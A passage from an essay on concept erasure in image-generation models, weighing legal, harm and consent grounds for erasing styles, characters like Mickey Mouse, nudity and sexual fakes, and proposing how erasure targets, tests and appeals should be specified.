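What copyright protects also changes over time. On 1 January 2027 the Mickey cartoons of 1931 will enter the public domain in the United States, so an edit that matched American law exactly in December 2026 would be too broad within weeks. A company can update the filter on its own service every New Year, but it can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

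The consent view also needs a time limit. If Disney could refuse for ever, its refusal would cover *Steamboat Willie* too, and the public domain would mean little to anyone using a model. Disney itself benefited from such limits when its 1930 Mickey cartoons used Rossini's century-old *William Tell* overture without needing his heirs' permission.

### Nudity

A painting of an invented nude is lawful, harms nobody and needs nobody's permission. On the harm view, a developer who releases weights for download should still erase nudity, because no available edit reliably blocks a fake nude of a real schoolteacher while allowing that painting. All three views oppose the fake, but they disagree about how many harmless pictures it is reasonable to lose to prevent it.

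Under EU law, nudes of unidentifiable people remain lawful, but providers are also expected to guard against foreseeable fakes. A developer of downloadable weights could therefore end up erasing lawful pictures to comply.

A hosted service can be more selective, but to block fakes of one woman, the company has to be able to recognise her. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier version of this problem at Facebook, which asked users to upload the intimate pictures they wanted it to find and remove. Some people would understandably refuse. A company could instead block sexual edits of every uploaded photograph, but this would also block edits made with consent.

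### Four rules for combining the views

A developer who partly agrees with all three views needs a rule for combining them. The table applies four rules to the same seven targets. The ranking rule puts law first, then harm, then consent.

| Target | Erase what any view names | Erase only what all name | Rank the views | Keep separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
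| Living illustrator | Erase the name | Keep | Keep the style, erase the name | Weaken the name on request, leave the work out of the next training set |
| Studio's look | Erase the name and characters | Keep | Keep the look, suppress characters, erase the name on request | Weaken the name on request, filter for characters |
| Mickey Mouse | Erase every version | Keep | Suppress later versions, so far as an edit can | Filter on the service, country by country |
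| Nudity in general | Erase | Keep | Keep | Erase from downloadable weights only |
| Sexual fakes of adults | Prevent | Prevent only where the law covers the generator | Prevent, but without erasing nudity | Prevent, with the strictest tests |
| Sexual images of children | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent, but without erasing nudity | Prevent, and remove abuse images from the training data |

**Erase whatever any view names.** This rule misses the fewest complaints, but it lets the most demanding claimant control the list. Under the legal view, it wrongly erases *Steamboat Willie* and life drawing. Under the harm view, it does not account for the damage that erasing many concepts does to neighbouring ones, and a list of artists who object could run to thousands. The rule can even fail under the consent view, because erasing the styles of artists who refuse may also erase the similar styles of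 illustrators who are happy to be in the model.

**One rule is to erase only what qualifies under every view.** Developers then never erase something merely because one group dislikes it. But the law seldom requires them to erase an artist's name, so the rule rarely helps artists. It doesn't help Disney either, even with versions of Mickey that the company plainly owns, because those don't qualify under the harm view.

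The rule also defeats itself, because views that agree on which images are wrong can still disagree on which edit to make. On all three views, sexual images of children should be prevented, but not all three support erasing nudity. A developer of downloadable weights therefore could not use the broad edit that would do most to prevent such images.

**Ranking the views** is less subtle than it sounds. Suppose law comes first. Everything a model can draw is either lawful or unlawful, so if the developer keeps everything lawful, harm and consent never affect what is erased. If lawful content can still be erased because of harm or lack of consent, the developer ends up erasing whatever any of the three views would erase, and the order makes no difference.

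A ranking of the views is a real compromise only if the developer separates what lawmakers deliberately left free from what they have not yet considered. In the table, style, early Mickey Mouse and nudes of invented people count as deliberately left free. Names, and in the United States the tools for making sexual fakes, count as not yet considered, so the next view in the ranking applies to them.

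The resulting rule follows lawmakers' decisions more closely than the other rules do. But it keeps nudity in downloadable weights, which is a serious mistake on the harm view. It also leaves artists without a say over training wherever courts decide training is fair use. A supporter of the legal view would point out that the developer is deciding which omissions in the law were intentional.

Other orders of priority have different faults. If harm came first, the model would still draw versions of Mickey that Disney can sue over. If consent came first, one painter's refusal could justify a global edit that makes the model worse at reproducing a dozen other painters' styles.

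**One rule is to keep a separate list for each reason for erasure** and let the developer choose the remedy that best answers each reason. This fits the recommendations of Bogen and colleagues, who treat editing as one tool among several and advise researchers to test each method against the law or policy it is meant to serve. The three lists are an inference from that advice.

The harm list would be the shortest and get the strongest treatment: global edits to downloadable weights, filters on hosted services, and removal of abuse images from the training data. The legal list would mostly hold characters and memorised works, and the developer would enforce it by checking pictures on its own service. It would edit the weights only where the protected thing has clear limits and few closely related concepts. The consent list would hold creators' names and their refusals to have their work used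 for training. The developer could remove the names at once, but could act on the refusals only when it trains the next model.

This rule still has failures under each view. A supporter of the legal view can complain that a company has erased lawful nudes, and Disney can complain that people at home can still draw later versions of Mickey Mouse. On the harm view, an illustrator may go on losing work to imitations that never use their name. On the consent view, the current model has still learned from artists who refused. But separate lists are the most defensible of the four rules, because each of these failures is smaller than the corresponding failure under at least one of the others, and the developer can explain it to the person it affects.

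Although the lists are separate, edits from all of them change the same weights. A developer therefore has to test the finished model against every target, since a later edit may undo an earlier one. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, recommends splitting a mixed request into parts, each with its own tests. It suggests combining the results by taking either the worst one or a weighted average.

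The rule for combining test results can change whether an erasure seems acceptable. Suppose a developer erases five painters' names and sexual fakes of real people. In tests, prompts with the painters' names never reproduce their styles, but 6% of attempts to make a fake succeed. If all six targets are weighted equally, the average failure rate is 1%, which sounds acceptable, while the worst is 6%. Reporting the worst result is safer, but it treats a 6% failure rate on a painter's name as equally serious. It would be better to give each target its own threshold and not combine the results.

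### What a stated target should contain

Most published advice on choosing targets deals with a narrower question than what to erase. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, uses "target" to mean the concept that replaces the erased one, and finds that the best replacement is closely related to the erased concept but not a synonym for it. This is useful to someone who has already decided to erase Mickey Mouse, but it doesn't help them make that decision.

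Feng and colleagues come closer. They complain that researchers rarely specify a target fully, and they divide a proper specification into three parts: the range of prompts over which the target must stay suppressed, the things the model must still be able to draw, and a way to judge whether the target is present in a picture. The developer then looks for the edit that does the least damage while keeping failures below a limit. In slightly simplified notation:

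$$\min_Q \; D(Q) + \lambda B(Q) + \mu C(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(Q) \le \epsilon$$

$Q$ is the edited model's behaviour. $D$ measures how much the edit changes the model's pictures in general, $B$ measures how much it damages concepts close to the target, and $C$ measures the resources it requires. $R$ is how often the target still appears under the kind of prompt that is hardest to suppress.

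The formula leaves the important choices to the developer. $\lambda$ sets how much damage to neighbours matters, and $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. For a painter's name, $\lambda$ should be high, because other people's livelihoods depend on the neighbours. For sexual images of children, $\epsilon$ should be as close to zero as anyone can establish, even if this damages neighbours. The specification should state why the developer wants to erase the target, because nobody can set these numbers sensibly without knowing the reason.

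The table fills in a fuller statement for two invented cases.

| Entry | An illustrator's name | Sexual content in a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Consent | Harm to people depicted, with legal duties in some countries |
| Exact object | The link between the name, including misspellings, and the illustrator's style; "illustration" replaces it | Realistic sexual activity and exposed intimate parts, for any person |
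| Who decided | The illustrator asked, and a named manager agreed | The developer's board, after hearing from victims, doctors and artists |
| Scope | Prompt-specific | Global |
| Removal or suppression | Suppression now, removal at the next training | Both before release |
| Neighbours to keep | Similar illustrators, watercolour, fairy-tale scenes | Clothed people, sculpture, simple medical diagrams |
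| Test and threshold | People who know the work recognise the style in at most 5 of 100 pictures | No failures in 30,000 lawful test pictures of women, and none in 30,000 of men |
| Appeal and review | The illustrator can change their mind, and other artists can report damage to their styles | Artists and clinics can challenge the scope, victims can report failures, and the board reviews both at each release |

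The entries for scope, neighbours and the test follow Feng and colleagues. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) supports the same division, since it proposes checking the target, related concepts, and everything else the model should preserve. The entry on removal or suppression comes from Bogen and colleagues. The remaining entries and the thresholds in the table are inferences from the disputes over these cases.

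Separate entries for the rationale and the exact object would expose many weak targets before anyone edited a model. A researcher who gave "copyright" as the rationale for erasing "Van Gogh's style" would be unable to name a work still in copyright. For "Mickey Mouse", the researcher would have to specify the version of the character and the country. Feng and colleagues warn against turning a "legally scoped removal request into broad creative suppression", and stating the object exactly makes that harder to do by accident.

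The entry on who decided matters most when the developer goes beyond the law. An artist who finds that a model can no longer draw nudes should at least be able to learn who made that choice and ask them to reconsider. Appeals also need a deadline. One possible template is California's privacy law, which gives businesses 45 days to answer a request to delete personal data, extendable to 90. If an appeal against the developer's own edit succeeds, the developer can switch off a filter the same day, but for downloadable weights it would have to release a new version.

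Developers should not publish every statement in full. Harassers would learn whom to look for from a public list of women who have asked to be erased, and a detailed account of which prompts still get past the erasure would be a guide to making the fakes. For targets like these, an independent auditor could read the full statement in confidence, and the developer could publish only the general category, the number of requests and the overall test results.
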